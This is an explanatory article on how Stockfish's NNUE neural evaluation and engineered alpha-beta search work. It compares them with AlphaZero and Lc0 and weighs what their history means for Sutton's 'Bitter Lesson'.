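# Stockfish's neural evaluation, hybrid engines and the bitter lesson

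## What does the bitter lesson claim, and how do chess engines work?

Stockfish is a free, open-source program that plays chess, known as a chess engine. For years it was the strongest conventional engine, meaning one that scores positions using rules written by people and chooses moves with a fast search. Between 2020 and 2023 its developers replaced those rules with a small neural network but kept the search, which is heavily engineered for chess. The result is a hybrid engine that combines a learned evaluation with a search designed by people. It has stayed ahead of the pure neural engines, which follow AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017. In those engines, a large network trained on games the program plays against itself guides a much simpler search.

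That record seems to conflict with one of the best-known arguments about progress in AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that general methods which exploit computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Rich Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from the rewards their actions bring. Chess is the essay's first example, so if human design still wins at chess, part of the argument may need amending.

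### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He says researchers mostly work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to improve results. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the rest.

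Sutton bases the bitter lesson on four observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. Breakthroughs then come from the opposite approach, which is to scale up search and learning. The lesson is bitter because that approach beats the one researchers preferred.

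Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, although "scaling" now usually means training bigger networks. An engine that examines tens of millions of positions a second already uses the first of these methods.

Sutton also concedes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other". He thinks they tend to in practice, because time spent on one is time taken from the other, researchers get attached to an approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a method until it can no longer make good use of more computation. These are claims about how research usually goes, so one program in which both kept improving together would not refute the argument. Sutton approves of some built-in structure in vision networks, such as convolution (applying the same small filter everywhere in an image) and certain invariances, but he never says in the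 essay exactly how much structure is too much.

Sutton's chess example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with "massive, deep search". Most computer-chess researchers had been pursuing methods that used human understanding of the game, and by Sutton's account they took the result badly. Go followed the same course 20 years later. Go researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and all of it turned out to be irrelevant or worse once someone applied search effectively at scale. Go also needed learning, in the form of a value function (an estimate of who is winning) trained by self-play. Sutton admits that learning did not play a big role in Deep Blue.

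### Scoring a position and looking ahead

Nearly every chess engine both scores positions and looks ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this division of work to the earliest days of computer chess. No machine can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it needs an evaluation function to give a numerical score to the positions where the search stops, without looking any further.

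A conventional engine calculates that number as a weighted sum. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first AlphaZero paper, describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish did this. People chose features such as material, pawn structure, king safety and the mobility of the pieces, and set their weights through a mixture of manual and automatic tuning. The sum is only reliable in quiet positions, so the engine first plays out any pending captures and checks.

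People have long disagreed about how chess programs should look ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that Claude Shannon's 1950 paper distinguished programs that follow every continuation to a fixed depth from programs that follow only the ones that seem important. Stockfish's ancestors used the first approach and AlphaZero used the second. The survey adds that Arthur Samuel's draughts program already combined a learned evaluation with tree search in the 1950s. The ideas are therefore as old as the field, but the early programs lacked computing power, which largely fits Sutton's argument.

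Conventional engines rely on alpha-beta search, which skips moves it can prove will not change the result. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has two replies to each. The engine scores the position after each reply in pawns, and positive scores favor White.

- After A, Black's replies lead to +0.3 and +0.6. Black will pick the one that is worse for White, so A is worth +0.3.
- After B, the first reply wins a knight for a pawn and leaves White at −2.0. The engine stops here. Whatever the second reply leads to, B is now worth −2.0 at most, and White already has +0.3 from A. This is the cutoff.
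- After C, the replies lead to +0.5 and +0.8. C is worth +0.5, and White plays it.

The engine scored five positions instead of six, and no score for the sixth could have changed its choice. The number of positions it has to score depends heavily on the order in which it considers the moves. If it had started with C, it could have ruled out A and B after one reply each and needed only four scores. In the order B, A, C, it would have needed all six.

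The saving is large on a real tree. With w moves at every turn and a depth of d turns, there are w^d final positions. Plaat shows that any method must examine at least w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 of them to be certain of the answer. For ten moves and six turns, that is 1,999 out of a million. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta reaches this minimum, so it can look about twice as far ahead as a search that examines every position, for the same effort. Good programs get close to the minimum because, according to Plaat, the first move they try is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

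A modern engine also takes shortcuts that aren't guaranteed to be safe. Stockfish searches moves late in its list less deeply, on the assumption that the better ones came earlier, and it abandons lines that look hopeless. Such shortcuts make up much of the engineered structure in a conventional engine, meaning the parts that people designed specifically for chess.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the machine in Sutton's essay, was an alpha-beta engine built with specialized chess chips. Its designers' slides for the chip conference Hot Chips describe a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 16 chess chips per node, 480 in total, that examined 200 million positions a second on average. The slides also describe chip speed as "secondary" and give the design aim as putting every evaluation term from the chess books onto the chip, along with new terms for every known weakness of computer players.

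Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who responded to Sutton's essay as a self-described outsider, emphasizes this. Deep Blue scored positions with roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature applied to a rook behind a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn and so open the file. It gave the rook about half the credit it would get for an open file, and Deep Blue's builders considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen concludes that the machine was a triumph of both search and expert knowledge.

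That seems right, and it weakens the essay's first example. Deep Blue is good evidence that deep search beats approaches without it. But its builders kept using human knowledge, so it is little evidence about whether that knowledge stops helping once the search is deep.

### The AlphaZero design

AlphaZero gave up most of the chess knowledge built into other engines. It had no hand-written evaluation, opening book or search shortcuts. Silver and colleagues list the standard techniques of a chess engine and report that AlphaZero used none of them.

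Its central part is a large neural network that takes in a position and returns two things: a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's result (the value), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights. The program then plays itself, running 800 simulated lines of play before each move, and after each game it adjusts the network in two ways. The value should come closer to the actual result, and the move probabilities should come closer to the share of simulations that the search gave each move. In symbols, training minimises

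(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights,

where z is the result, v the predicted value, π(a) the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) the network's probability for that move. A better network makes for a better search, which in turn supplies better training targets. For chess this took about nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

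The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree towards moves that look promising. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at every step, follows the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value found so far below move a, P(a) is the probability the network gives that move, N(a) counts the visits to it, N counts the visits to the position, and c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

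Suppose a position has two legal moves and 100 visits so far, and c is 1.5. Braun (2026) used this value of c to train a small engine of this type in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. The first move has probability 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.20. Its exploration term is 0.11, so it scores 0.31. The second move has probability 0.4, 19 visits and an average value of 0.05. Its exploration term is 0.30, so it scores 0.35 and the search tries it next. If its average stays at 0.05, the first move leads again after four more visits. If one of those visits finds a strong continuation, the average rises and the search keeps visiting the second move.

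The rule can also leave a good move with too little search. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave a well-known, difficult chess puzzle to Stockfish 14 and to Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), the volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero's design after DeepMind kept the code private. Lc0's network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4% and a tempting capture 15.8%. Of the 60 million positions Lc0 searched, 92.5% followed the capture, and it never found the forced mate. Stockfish found it in about 24 minutes. Once the experimenters played the first move for it, however, Lc0 needed 5.5 million positions to find the mate, while Stockfish needed around 500 million. This single puzzle is no guide to overall strength, but it shows how differently the two engines distribute their search.

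Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version of their AlphaZero work, that AlphaZero beat the 2016 version of Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. In the earlier paper, they justified abandoning alpha-beta by arguing that a neural network makes occasional large errors. These errors tend to cancel in Monte Carlo tree search, which averages over many evaluations, while alpha-beta carries the most extreme score up to the top of the tree. Earlier results seemed to support this. NeuroChess, a 1990s program that put a neural evaluation into a conventional search, won only 13% of its games against the engine GnuChess. Later attempts reached master and even grandmaster level, but as of 2017 no neural alpha-beta engine had kept up with engines that used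 faster hand-written evaluation. Stockfish's later switch to a neural network went against this expectation.

Even AlphaZero had some human input. Its designers gave it the rules, an input format that matches the board, and a cap on game length. They thought some of the conventional techniques would probably make it stronger, but left them out to test learning from self-play alone.

### Elo

Comparisons between engines usually come in Elo points. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

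E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A 200-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 76%. Conversely, a match score s implies a lead of 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) points. Braun's engine won 51 games, drew 38 and lost 11 against a version of Stockfish limited to 100,000 positions per move. That is a score of 70%, or a lead of 147 points.

Ratings are meaningful only relative to the pool of players and the conditions that produced them. Draws also keep rating gaps small, since strong engines draw most of their games from ordinary openings. An engine that wins ten games out of a hundred and draws the rest leads by only 35 points.

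### What would count for and against Sutton in chess

Nielsen's sharpest complaint about the essay is that Sutton doesn't say how long "ultimately" is. It could mean five years or a hundred. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that Deep Blue would have trounced an AlphaZero-style program in 1997, and Sutton could accept that without changing his claim. No single match can settle a claim about the long run, so the useful evidence is about what happens as computation grows.

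The strongest support for Sutton's claim would come if pure neural engines overtook the engineered ones on hardware of similar cost, then widened the gap as both got more hardware. Weaker support would come if a learned evaluation replaced the hand-written one inside an otherwise engineered program and the old hand-written terms stopped adding anything. Hand-written knowledge would then have plateaued and been replaced, but only in evaluation, not in search.

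Engineered structure that stayed useful as computation grew would be evidence against the bitter lesson. One test would be to replace a hybrid engine's chess-specific search rules with something generic or learned, and measure the loss in Elo at several computation budgets. If the loss shrank towards zero as the budget grew, the rules would be a stopgap, as Sutton predicts, but a steady or growing loss would be a real problem for his essay. A long run of hybrid victories at rising budgets would also be evidence against it, though less clear, because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and AlphaZero's descendants run on graphics chips or similar accelerators, and there is no neutral way to equate computation on the two.

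Sutton recommends search, so Stockfish's deep search is not evidence against him. Neither is an engine leading in a given year because of human knowledge, which he predicts in the second of his four observations. It is harder to decide what counts as human knowledge. Alpha-beta is a general method because it works for any game in which two opponents take turns and can see the whole board. A pruning rule that depends on the value of a captured piece is chess knowledge. Searching late moves less deeply falls somewhere in between, because people thought of it, but if automatic tuning over millions of games sets its numbers, the rule comes partly from computation.

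## How does Stockfish's neural evaluation work?

The design of Stockfish's network comes from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. In *EUNN*, Yu Nasu (2018) proposed a neural network that an ordinary processor could run about as fast as the much simpler evaluation functions shogi programs already used. Nasu named the design NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". The paper accompanied a tournament entry and explains the design and the reasons for it, but contains no experiments.

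Most strong shogi programs of the time scored a position by adding up learned weights for groups of three pieces, one of them a king. This sum is easy to update when a piece moves, because the program only has to subtract the weights of the groups that have disappeared and add the weights of the new ones. But a group contributes the same amount whatever else is on the board, so, as Nasu points out, the sum can't represent an arrangement of pieces that helps in one situation and is wasted in another, whereas a neural network can. Large networks had already succeeded in Go, but they ran on graphics cards, which are only efficient when they process many positions at once. Nasu wanted an evaluation as flexible as a network but as fast to compute as a sum.

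### Pairs of king and piece

An NNUE network takes in a position as a long list of zeros and ones. In the first chess version, which Stockfish's developers adopted in August 2020, each entry stands for the player's own king on a particular square combined with a particular kind of piece on another square. With 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece (pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen in two colours) and 64 squares for that piece, there are 40,960 combinations. The network actually had 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs, according to the reference page *Stockfish NNUE*. The extra input for each king square was left over from shogi, where players can drop captured pieces back onto the board. At the start of a game, 30 of the inputs are 1, one for each piece other than the kings, and every capture reduces that number.

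The program keeps two such lists, one from White's point of view and one from Black's. Each list pairs the pieces only with that side's king, which is why Nasu called the scheme HalfKP, for "half king-piece". The network still gets the enemy king's position from the other list, and this takes less computation than pairing every piece with both kings.

Each list feeds a first layer of 256 units. A unit adds up its weights for the inputs that are 1, adds a constant, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Both lists use the same weights. The program then joins the two sets of 256 numbers, starting with the set for the side to move, because the same arrangement of pieces can be good or bad depending on whose turn it is. The 512 numbers go through a layer of 32 units, another layer of 32 and a single output, the score. Without the clipping, all these layers would be equivalent to one weighted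 sum. Clipping makes the effect of one piece depend on the others, because once a unit's output has reached 0 or 1, moving its sum further in the same direction doesn't change the output.

People chose to pair every piece with the king. *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (Lombardo, 2024), a thesis from the University of Buenos Aires, describes the simplest alternative, which has 768 inputs, one for each combination of 64 squares, six kinds of piece and two colours. Those inputs record only where the pieces are. Pairing lets a pawn on f2 have one set of weights when its king is on g1, just behind it, and another when the king is on c1. The scheme therefore builds in the expert judgement that a piece's value depends heavily on where the king is, but training sets all the values, using scores from searches of millions of positions.

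The first version of the network made Stockfish much stronger, even though some of its input design was wrong for chess. To view the board from Black's side, it rotated the board by 180 degrees, which suits shogi. But in chess the two armies start as mirror images, with the kings facing each other, so the rotation put Black's king on d1 where White's was on e1. The same pattern therefore used different weights for the two colours, and the network had to learn it twice.

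### The cost of a move

If the program computed the first layer like an ordinary neural network layer, multiplying every input by each of its weights, it would need 41,024 × 256 = 10,502,144 multiplications for each side, or about 21 million for both.

Nearly all of that work would be multiplying by zero. Each input has a column of 256 weights, one for each unit. Because every input is either 0 or 1, the program can skip multiplication and just add up the columns of the inputs that are 1. With 30 such inputs, this takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions per side.

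A search can do better still, since it usually reaches a position by making one move from a position it has just dealt with. Suppose White plays the pawn from e2 to e4. In White's list the input for "king e1, own pawn e2" changes from 1 to 0 and the input for "king e1, own pawn e4" changes from 0 to 1. If v is the saved set of 256 sums and W the column for an input, then

v(after) = v(before) − W(king e1, pawn e2) + W(king e1, pawn e4).

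That is two columns, or 512 additions and subtractions. Black's list changes in the same way, with Black's king and an enemy pawn, so a quiet move takes 1,024 operations. A capture also removes the captured piece, which adds a third column on each side and brings the total to 1,536.

The program can only update saved sums in the first layer, where it stores the values before clipping and they change by simple addition. One pawn move can change all 512 sums, so the program has to calculate the later layers in full, which takes 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications.

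| Method | First layer, both sides | Later layers | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 21,004,288 | 17,440 | 21,021,728 |
| Sparse, 30 active inputs per side | 15,360 | 17,440 | 32,800 |
| Incremental, quiet move | 1,024 | 17,440 | 18,464 |

By this count, most of the saving comes from skipping the zeros, which cuts the work by a factor of about 640. Updating, which the design is named after, then cuts it by a further factor of 1.8.

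King moves are the exception. If White's king goes from e1 to f1, every active input in White's list changes, because each one includes the king's square. With all the pieces on the board, updating would mean subtracting 30 columns and adding 30 others, so it takes less work to start again and add up the 30 new ones. Black's list doesn't change, because in HalfKP it leaves out White's king. A quiet king move then takes 7,680 additions in the first layer instead of 1,024. Kings move most in endgames, when there are fewer pieces to add up. With eight pieces besides the kings, the new sum takes only 2,048 additions.

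### Integers and vector instructions

The speed also depends on how the processor does the arithmetic. The network is trained with decimal numbers, but the engine runs a version rounded to small integers, which is called quantisation. Ronald de Man, who ported the network to another version of Stockfish, explains the calculation in *Stockfish NNUE*. The first layer's weights and sums are 16-bit integers. The program clips each sum to the range 0 to 127, which fits into 8 bits, and multiplies the results by 8-bit weights. It adds the products into 32-bit totals, divides these by 64 and clips them to 0–127 again.

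In the values that pass between layers, 127 stands for 1.0, and in the weights of the later layers, 64 stands for 1.0. For example, the program stores a value of 0.8 as 102 and a weight of 0.5 as 32. Their product is 3,264, and dividing by 64 gives 51, which represents 51/127, or about 0.402. The exact answer is 0.4. Weights in the later layers can range only from about −1.98 to +1.98, in steps of 1/64. Dividing by 64 takes almost no time, because a processor can do it by shifting the binary digits six places.

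Lombardo measured the effect of rounding by running both versions of a network on 100,000 positions. Almost all of their estimates of winning chances differed by at most three percentage points, and the thesis cites a report from Stockfish's team that errors of up to 5% don't affect playing strength. The network has only a few layers, so rounding errors have little opportunity to build up. Integers even have an advantage in the first layer, where exact addition and subtraction keep the saved sums from drifting away from the correct values over many updates.

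Small integers speed up the evaluation because modern processors have vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. Nasu designed the network around AVX2, a set of vector instructions that handle 256 bits at a time, or sixteen 16-bit numbers or thirty-two 8-bit ones. Adding a column of 256 weights then takes 16 addition instructions. Updating after a quiet move takes 64, compared with 960 for adding up all the columns again, and the later layers take at least 545 multiplication instructions. Updating saves a larger share of the work by this count than in the table, because each instruction handles twice as many of the later layers' 8-bit numbers as of the 16-bit numbers in the columns.

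It also saves memory traffic. The first layer's weights take up 21 megabytes, too much for a processor's fastest memory, while those of the later layers take up about 17 kilobytes. Nasu reports that the old shogi evaluations spent most of their time fetching scattered weights from memory. NNUE reads each column of weights as one continuous block, which leaves more time for arithmetic. According to a comment in Stockfish's source file *nnue feature transformer*, the engine updates its sums in tiles small enough to fit into the processor's registers, the few slots that hold the numbers it is working on.

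### Small networks and large ones

A processor core that searches a million positions a second has one microsecond, or roughly 4,000 clock cycles, for each position, including the time to generate moves and run the search. About 600 vector instructions fit in that time. The dense calculation would need about 1.3 million, which would slow the core to a few thousand positions a second.

Nasu picked the layer sizes so that the shogi program could search as many positions a second as with the old evaluation. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was faster to calculate, so switching to the first network roughly halved the engine's search speed, but the network's better scores made up for the slowdown. Lombardo describes this as the basic trade-off in the design: a faster network lets the engine search deeper, while a more accurate one can help it find stronger moves in a shallower search and may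 also help it prune.

A graphics card wouldn't help Stockfish. Alpha-beta search often needs one position's score to determine whether to search the next, so it evaluates positions one at a time. With a network this small, sending each position to a graphics card and waiting for the score takes longer than the calculation itself. Lc0's Monte Carlo tree search can evaluate positions in batches, which suits a graphics card and allows a far larger network.

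Lc0's recent networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. They have on the order of 100 million weights and use most of them once for each of the 64 squares, which takes about 6 billion multiplications per position. That is several hundred thousand times as many operations as the first chess NNUE needed after a quiet move. For the 26th season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), in 2024, Lc0 ran its BT4 network on two A100 graphics cards. At those cards' theoretical peak speed, a network of this size could evaluate roughly 50,000 positions a second. According to the release notes for version 18, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second on the highest-end hardware. The ratio of 10,000 to 1 is only a rough guide because the machines are so different, but it reflects how much more computation Lc0 puts into judging each position and how many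 fewer positions it examines as a result.

The large networks have also become more efficient. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that BT4 is nearly 300 Elo stronger than the project's best convolutional network when both pick moves without searching, although BT4 has fewer weights and needs less computation. Convolution, the structure AlphaZero used, passes information between neighbouring squares, so a piece on h8 takes at least seven steps to affect the network's representation of a1, even though a bishop on h8 can attack a1 in one move. A transformer can connect any two squares directly.

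### Wider first layers

Stockfish's network has also grown, mostly where growth adds little computation. For Stockfish 14, released in 2021, the developers widened the first layer to 520 units per side, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. They also added the kings to the list of pieces, which made 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056 inputs per side, and replaced the rotated board with a flipped one.

The same version has eight copies of the later layers, and Stockfish picks one based on the number of pieces on the board. One copy handles positions with 29 to 32 pieces, the next handles 25 to 28, and so on. Only one copy runs at a time, so the other seven use memory but add almost no computing time. Chess players judge openings and endgames differently, and this design builds in that distinction but leaves training to determine what the differences are.

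In August 2021 the developers began mirroring the board where necessary to keep the king on the right half, which halved the number of inputs to 22,528. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021), a page from a site that tests new versions of Stockfish and reprints the developers' notes, records the change. Left and right are nearly equivalent in chess, apart from castling, so the mirroring uses knowledge of a symmetry and hardly any knowledge of strategy. It resembles the invariances in vision networks that Sutton approves of in *The Bitter Lesson*.

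The first layer then grew from 1,024 units to 1,536 in May 2023. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230531-0651* (2023) credits a contributor known as Vizvezdenec with the idea of exploring larger networks after recent improvements in the training data. By 2025 the first layer had 3,072 units, as Stockfish's source file *nnue architecture* shows, while the next layer had shrunk from 32 units to 15. The engine also skips zero values entering that next layer. These choices all follow from how little computation an update takes. At 3,072 units, adding up 30 columns for each side would take 184,320 additions, but a quiet move changes only two columns per side and takes 12,288.

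With 22,528 inputs and 3,072 units, the first layer had about 69 million weights, making it comparable in size to one of Lc0's transformers. More weights, better data and a larger training effort made the network stronger, much as Sutton would expect. But it could grow this large only because Nasu had found a structure that lets the engine use just a small fraction of the weights after each move.

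From 2024 to May 2026, Stockfish had two networks. Stockfish 16.1 added the second, with a first layer of just 128 units, to score lopsided positions quickly. The developers removed it because maintaining and training a second network had become a burden, they explained in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026), although the engine ran about 2.5% slower without it. Over some 387,000 games with very long thinking times, the removal lowered Stockfish's rating by about half an Elo point, less than the developers would have expected from the loss of speed alone. They concluded that the small network's less accurate scores had been weakening the engine's play. In one game, Stockfish misjudged a fortress, a defensive setup that holds despite a large material deficit, because the deficit was so large that the small network scored every position.

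### Threat inputs

All the input schemes up to this point encoded where the pieces were, but not which pieces attacked which. To determine whether a rook on d1 attacks a queen on d7, a network has to detect that both are on the d-file and that the five squares between them are empty. This is hard to compute with one wide layer and a few narrow ones.

Version 10 of Stockfish's architecture, SFNNv10, adds "threat inputs", which directly encode attacks between pieces. The developers merged it in November 2025 and released it with Stockfish 18 in 2026. According to their note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), each threat input stands for a pair of pieces on particular squares, and it is 1 when the second piece is on a square that the first one attacks. Defending a piece of the same colour also counts. The architecture keeps the inputs that pair pieces with the king. The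 engines Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess used threat inputs before Stockfish did, and Stockfish's contributors took more than half a year to adapt them.

These inputs take more computation to update. If a pawn moves to d4 and blocks the rook on d1, the input for "rook d1 attacks queen d7" changes to 0 and the one for "rook d1 attacks pawn d4" changes to 1. The attacks by and on the pawn also change. One quiet move can therefore switch many inputs on or off, and the engine has to work out which. It was unclear whether better scores would make up for the lost speed.

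The developers tested the new network against the old one on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers play games to check each proposed change. The wins and losses in their note correspond to a gain of about 2 Elo with short thinking times, 4 with long ones and 7 with very long ones. If that trend is real, a feature people designed for chess became more valuable as computation increased, which would matter for the bitter lesson. The evidence is suggestive at best. Fishtest stops a test as soon as the result is clear enough, which tends to exaggerate gains, and the longest test accidentally ran with half the usual memory. The tests also compared two separately trained networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the inputs.

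The gain also depended on the processor. On ARM chips, which are used in phones and recent Macs, the developers measured a gain of about 14 Elo at the long time control. In a remark reposted in the forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025), they put the gain at around 15 Elo on ARM but called the change neutral "so far" on x86, the usual type of desktop processor. The value of a piece of chess knowledge to Stockfish therefore depends partly on how quickly a given chip can process it.

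Threat inputs may also have changed the best size for the first layer. sscg13, the developer who submitted them to Stockfish, wrote in the forum thread *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* (2026) that the inputs slow an engine by a fixed amount and so are only worth using in a large network. But sscg13 also expected a 300-megabyte network with threat inputs to be around 100 Elo weaker than a 100-megabyte one, guessing from the file sizes that their first layers had 3,072 and 1,024 units. The person sscg13 was answering had tested two such networks and found the larger one marginally better, so the best size seems to depend on the engine and its training data.

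Lc0's transformers and Stockfish's threat inputs both address the difficulty that chess pieces act over long distances. Lc0 switched to a general mechanism that can learn which squares matter to each other, but this takes billions of operations per position. Stockfish calculates the attacks from the rules of chess, which takes far less computation but works only because people knew that attacks were worth calculating.

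### What has changed since Stockfish 18

Stockfish 19 replaced the architecture of Stockfish 18 with SFNNv16. Its release note, reprinted in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), is dated 5 September 2026. According to Stockfish's announcement, SFNNv16 keeps the threat inputs but drops some redundant ones and adds inputs for pairs of pawns. Training now also accounts for rounding the weights to integers, so that they still work well afterwards.

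The developers had been adding and removing inputs all year. In February they removed the inputs for attacks on kings, which made the network 13 megabytes smaller and cut about 0.8 input changes per update. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) shows that the smaller network passed its tests for loss of playing strength. In April they added inputs for pawns that push against other pawns. The results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) suggest that this added between one and three Elo points, and the longer of the two tests took almost 124,000 games to confirm the gain.

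Lombardo exaggerates in writing that Stockfish 16.1 eliminated "all human aspects" from its evaluation when it dropped the hand-written one, and the claim has become less accurate since. When Stockfish's developers introduced NNUE in 2020, they contrasted its "basic inputs" with the chess concepts that experts had handcrafted for the old evaluation. The new network's inputs include attacks, blocked pawns and pairs of pawns, which are closer to those concepts than anything in the 2020 network. Pawn structure was one of the features that people had chosen and weighted in the 2016 version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat. In the new network, people still choose which relations between pieces get their own weights, but training determines whether a blocked pawn is good or bad, and by how much, in each position.

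## Which parts of Stockfish are learned, and which are still written by people?

Training now sets nearly all the numbers in Stockfish's evaluation, while people still write the rules of its search. The switch to a trained evaluation took about four years. In 2019 Hisayori Noda, a Japanese programmer known online as Nodchip, put Nasu's shogi network into Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, Noda wanted to give back to the Stockfish community. In the summer of 2020, many more volunteers began to train and test networks, and the new version became stronger than the ordinary one.

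### From hand-written to learned evaluation

Stockfish's developers added the network to the official program on 6 August 2020, at first as an option that users had to switch on. The Stockfish announcement reports that the network gained 93 Elo over the hand-written evaluation in 60,000 games, played on one processor thread with ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move. It gained 89 Elo in 40,000 games with twice the time and eight threads. The gain was almost the same with sixteen times the computation, which is some evidence that a deeper search doesn't make up for a worse evaluation.

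Stockfish 12, the first release to include the network, came out the following month and was about 130 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11. Its developers wrote in the release announcement that it would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost. (In a game pair, two engines play the same opening twice and swap colours.) They credited both the network and the retuning of the rest of the engine for the gain. The August tests suggest that the network itself contributed about 90 of the 130 points.

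Stockfish 12 still used the hand-written evaluation instead of the network when one side was far ahead in material. The hand-written evaluation was less accurate but faster, and if White is a queen up, a rough score is usually enough to show that White is winning.

The developers removed the hand-written evaluation on 11 July 2023, eleven days after they released Stockfish 16. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reprints their note explaining why. They had kept the old code frozen since Stockfish 12, hoping it would suggest new inputs for the network or ideas for the search, but it had not. It made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code and was used only in lopsided positions. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each, with a margin of error of about one point.

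By then the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The gap had been about 90 in August 2020. It grew partly because the developers had stopped improving the old evaluation and had tuned the search to work with the new one. But they stopped because improving it no longer seemed worth the effort, even though they thought it was "probably the best of its class". The learned evaluation replaced the hand-written one, and the old terms stopped adding anything except a little speed. This is the weaker of the two results that would support Sutton.

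But people have kept adjusting the network's score. Four days after the removal, the contributor Linmiao Xu reintroduced multipliers that scale the score according to the number of pawns on the board (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20230715-0716*, 2023).

### What the network learned from

The network that Stockfish's developers adopted in 2020 learned from millions of positions that Stockfish itself had scored by looking a moderate number of moves ahead. The network was trained to predict each score from the position alone.

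Suppose the hand-written evaluation gives a position +0.2, but a search eight turns deep finds that White must lose a pawn and returns −0.9. Training pushes the network towards −0.9. One such position teaches it very little, but over millions of them it can learn which arrangements of pieces tend to lose a pawn eight turns later. In its simplest form, training minimises the average of

(σ(f(x)) − σ(t(x)))²,

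where x is a position, f(x) the network's score, t(x) the score from the search, and σ a function that converts a score into an expected result between 0 and 1. The conversion makes the difference between +0.2 and −0.9 count for much more than the difference between +9 and +12, since White wins in both of the latter cases.

This is distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger or slower, system. Here the slower system was a search that used scores people had written, so some human chess knowledge reached the first networks indirectly, after the search had corrected many of its mistakes.

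Stockfish's developers later switched to training data from Lc0. The Chessprogramming Wiki reports that the Lc0 team provided billions of positions for training the network in Stockfish 14, released in July 2021. By Stockfish 18, the training data included more than 100 billion positions with Lc0 evaluations, according to the Stockfish announcement. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Lc0 network replace all the old scores with better ones, according to the release notes.

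Stockfish is partly a distillation of Lc0, a pure neural engine trained through self-play. Its network learns to approximate the evaluations of Lc0's much larger network with a tiny fraction of the computation.

Stockfish copies only Lc0's scores, not the move probabilities that guide Lc0's search. The hybrid design did not originally depend on Lc0 either, since the 2020 network beat the hand-written evaluation by about 90 Elo without Lc0's data.

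Lc0's data isn't necessary for a respectable engine either. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, June 2026) presents a hybrid engine whose network started from zero and learned only from games the engine had played against itself on one home computer. Hogarth puts its rating at about 3200 on the CCRL engine rating list. That is well below Stockfish, but one computer also generates far less data than Lc0's volunteers do. To measure how much Lc0's data adds to Stockfish's strength, someone would have to train the same architecture on an equal number of positions that Stockfish itself had scored.

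Stockfish and Lc0 aren't independent competitors, because Stockfish's network was trained on data from a version of Lc0. Stockfish also has a better search, so its wins over Lc0 are strong evidence of the value of engineered search. They are much weaker evidence about whether engine developers could have done without large-scale self-play.

In February 2026, people disagreed publicly about how long an engine can keep learning in this way. A blogger at girl.surgery estimated that a good network is about 200 Elo stronger than a bad one, while search adds about 1,200 Elo to either. A bad network with search would then be 1,000 Elo stronger than a good network without it, for an expected score of 99.7%, so the good network can be trained on the results of the bad one's search. The blogger concluded that reinforcement learning is needed only once, because after a single run of self-play has brought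 a program close to the best achievable level, developers can distil from its games for years, perhaps a decade.

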